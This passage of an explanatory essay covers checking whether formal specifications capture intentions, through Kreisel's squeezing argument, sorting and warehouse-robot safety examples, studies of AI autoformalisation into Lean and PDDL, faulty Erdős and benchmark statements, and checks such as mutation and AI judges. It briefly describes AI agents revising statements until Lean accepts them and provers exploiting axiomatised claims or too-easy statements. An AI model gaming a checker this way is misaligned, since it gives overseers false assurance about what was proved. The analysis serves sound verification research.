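| (1, 2) | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| (2, 1, 2) | reject | reject | reject | reject |

No proof inside a formal system can establish that a specification matches an intention, because a proof consists of formulas and an intention is not a formula. If the engineer writes her intention down as another formula, T, and proves that her specification is equivalent to T, she still has to ask whether T expresses what she meant. But a proof can help her find a mismatch. For example, a checker can confirm that the empty list satisfies the first version of her specification, and she knows that it shouldn't.

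### Kreisel's squeezing argument

People can still argue outside the formal system that a formal definition matches an informal idea, and sometimes the argument is very strong. The best-known example, which the logician Georg Kreisel gave in 1967, concerns logical validity. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words refer to and whatever the world contains. This leaves open, for instance, whether "whatever the world contains" covers collections too large to be mathematical sets. Logicians' formal definition covers only interpretations whose domains are sets, so a sentence could conceivably meet it without being informally valid.

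Kreisel's argument rules this out for first-order languages. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, sets it out in three premises:

1. If a sentence can be derived by the rules of first-order logic, it is informally valid.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true under every interpretation that set theory provides.
3. If a sentence is true under every interpretation that set theory provides, it can be derived by the rules of first-order logic.

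People accept premise 1 because each rule preserves truth whatever the words refer to. They accept premise 2 because an interpretation that made a sentence false would be a counterexample to its validity. Premise 3 is Gödel's completeness theorem. By these premises, every derivable sentence is informally valid, every informally valid sentence is true under every interpretation, and every sentence true under every interpretation is derivable. The three descriptions therefore apply to the same sentences, even though nobody has defined informal validity exactly.

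Even this argument requires accepting that there are sets no program can compute. It relies on the completeness theorem, and Eastaugh points out that the theorem is false if only computable sets exist.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives the general pattern. We need an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal concept, another that is clearly necessary, and a theorem that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. No such theorem holds for most vague concepts. For a man to be tall, being over seven feet is clearly sufficient and being at least five feet is clearly necessary, but many men meet the second condition without meeting the first.

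Smith also argues that Kreisel's argument doesn't apply to our everyday idea of validity, because that idea is too unclear. People may disagree about whether "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" is valid. They first have to decide that only the logical words keep their meanings, which makes the inference invalid, and this decision is not part of the proof. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, go further and claim that arguments like Kreisel's fail to capture a single informal notion of validity.

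### Sorted lists and safe robots

The final version of the sorting specification passes Smith's test. The sufficient condition is that the list is what a person would get by picking up numbered cards one at a time and inserting each into its place in a row. Anyone would agree that this puts the cards in order. The necessary condition is the specification itself, since a sorted list has to be in order and must not lose or gain any numbers. The theorem is that two lists in ascending order are identical if they contain the same numbers, each the same number of times, so any output that meets the specification is the one the card procedure produces.

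This argument fails if the engineer wants to sort customer orders by aisle number. "Sorted" doesn't specify whether two orders for the same aisle should keep their original sequence. She has to decide that before she can argue that any specification is right.

"Safe" is more like "tall" in that it has borderline cases. A robot without power in a locked, empty room is clearly safe, and a robot that crushes people is clearly not. But a robot that drives past Ann at walking speed with 0.4 m to spare is a borderline case, and no theorem can rule such robots out, because they exist. The engineer can bring the two conditions closer together, but then they become controversial. If she decides that "safe" means never moving within half a metre of a person, the robot requirement matches her concept exactly, but only because she has used the formula to define the concept. A theorem that links two conditions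 on a physical robot would also need domain assumptions, which Kreisel's argument doesn't.

### How often machine translations are right

Since few people can write formal languages fluently, researchers increasingly use AI models to translate requirements and theorems into them, which is called autoformalisation. A program can check a translation's grammar, but not whether it has the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents, reports that when leading language models translated English into temporal logic, more than 90% of the formulas were grammatical, but many did not capture the intended property.

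The survey's clearest figures come from a benchmark called Planetarium, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for objects, actions and goals. A program then checks whether each translation is equivalent to a correct one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations were correct. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues warn that verifying a plan against the wrong formula gives false assurance, because the verifier can find no violation in an unsafe plan.

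These figures are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o is old, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten earlier papers that met their criteria but that they had missed.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if Lean accepted its grammar and types and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases.

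The researchers' own agent, which used GPT-5.2 with several tools, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that were valid but rejected, and confirmed 54 as errors. One tool let the agent see Lean's error messages and try again. Compared with GPT-5.2 without any tools, this tool alone had the following effect:

| | No tools | With Lean's error messages |
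|---|---|---|
| Valid Lean | 54 | 203 |
| Valid and accepted as faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Valid but rejected | 9 | 76 |

The error messages helped a great deal, but almost half of the additional valid translations were not judged faithful. An agent that revises a statement until Lean accepts it can end up with a different theorem from the one intended.

One mistranslated textbook statement was that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a direct translation, but Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the "inverse" of any matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

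Two later models did much better without any tools. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each, whereas it had accepted 20.7% of its own. Two AI systems other than the judge, starting with Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the 54 rejections in turn. They attributed only 4 to translation errors and the rest to mistakes by the judge or flaws in the textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the older models' low scores are clearly out of date for textbook mathematics.

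Safety requirements may be harder to translate. Mathlib contains agreed definitions of groups and continuous functions, but no comparable library defines "person" or "harm". Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot tasks in which about a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that was missing from the robot's instructions or contradicted them, so some of those robots may have done exactly what people asked.

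### An open problem with an easier Lean statement

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved the Lean statement of Problem 124 without human help. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that this statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. AI systems also exposed errors in the statements of two other problems. Problem 56 lacked some necessary conditions, and Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0.

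Formal statements that are accidentally too easy are likely to be overrepresented among apparent solutions, because they are easier to prove. Suppose 1,000 open problems include 20 whose Lean statements are much too easy. If an AI system proves all 20 of those statements and only 5 of the others, 80% of its "solutions" don't solve the intended problem, even though only 2% of the statements were faulty.

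Ammanamanchi and colleagues also audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to measure AI provers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems with some duplicates, and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which had machine-checked evidence of a fault. Half of the 398 were in one collection, where each claim to be proved was written as an axiom, so a prover could "prove" the claim by citing it. Other faults made problems impossible to solve. The researchers corrected 20 faulty statements that two AI provers had failed to prove. One prover then solved 3 of them, and the other solved 2.

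In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Lean checks these proofs, so readers don't have to, unless the proof checker or Lean's runtime is faulty. Readers still need to read each theorem and every definition it uses to find out whether it is the result the manuscript describes.

### What the available checks can miss

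A vacuity test checks whether a specification can be satisfied trivially. The simplest kind is an attempt to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about repeating sequences in which the Lean assumptions contradicted one another, so a prover could ignore the mathematics and derive the conclusion in a few steps. The first sorting specification has no such contradiction and rejects some outputs, so it passes this kind of test. To expose the flaw, the engineer would have to try a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. For the robot requirement, the equivalent is a robot that never moves.

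Engineers can also use mutation, which means changing the specification slightly and checking whether the proof still succeeds. In the robot's proof, a trigger distance of 1.65 m was just enough to guarantee 0.5 m. If the engineer replaces 0.5 with 0.6 in the requirement, the proof should fail. If it still succeeds with 5 or 50, the assumptions are probably inconsistent. Mutation would also catch one of the mistranslations that Zhang and colleagues found. The textbook theorem had a condition on every loop in a region, but the Lean version of that condition was always true, so deleting it makes no difference to the theorem.

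*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) applies mutation to translators instead. It changes one number in the English text and checks whether the Lean version changes to match, which could expose a system that repeats a familiar problem from memory. But mutation only varies what somebody has already written. It can show that 0.5 matters to a proof, but not that 0.5 is the right number. The sorting engineer can't vary a clause she forgot, but she can change the program, for example by making it drop the last number, and notice that the specification still accepts it.

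Example cases check a specification directly against people's intentions, because a person decides which cases it should accept. The cases need to include bad outputs, because every correctly sorted list satisfies the first sorting specification, and examples of correct sorting alone would never reveal the mistake. Even then, the second version passes if the engineer doesn't think of lists with repeated numbers. Programs can help by searching for values that make a statement false, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers found 79 such counterexamples. This works for theorems, which should be true of everything they cover, but a robot requirement should be false of some robots, so a person still has to judge each case.

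Another option is to have two people or AI systems translate the same requirement independently and then try to prove the results equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did this with 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since the proof search was limited. Lean also verified the equivalence of nine pairs of translations in which GPT-5.2 had judged the two translations differently, so equivalence proofs can expose a judge's errors.

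However, two translators can make the same mistake, especially if the English text is ambiguous or incomplete. AI judges can also miss the same errors. Across the systems in the study that both judges graded, Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second judge removed very few. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors.

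The value of an AI judge's warnings also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of them and 99 good ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also got many false warnings when they used GPT-5.2 to look for known errors in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

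Human reviewers can compare a specification with what people want, including things nobody wrote down, but they make mistakes and disagree. On the rejected translations in Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time, and the majority accepted a statement that was false because it lacked the condition a ≤ b. Reviewers also have to know the conventions of the formal language. In Lean, for example, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. Some projects therefore combine several checks. For *MathAdv* (2026), a language model translates each problem, Lean checks the grammar, another model and a human expert compare the result with the original, and a second expert reviews it.

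For a safety requirement, reviewers have to check the designations as well as the formula. Suppose the warehouse engineer defines d as the distance from the robot's casing to the nearest part of any human body. The robot carries shelves, and a shelf may stick out 0.3 m beyond the casing, so it can pass 0.2 m from Ann while d is 0.5. The specification isn't vacuous, and changing the number makes the proof fail, as it should. Two translators working from the same English definition will probably write equivalent formulas, and any examples with an empty robot will give the right results. Someone who has watched a loaded robot turn a corner is most likely to notice the mistake.
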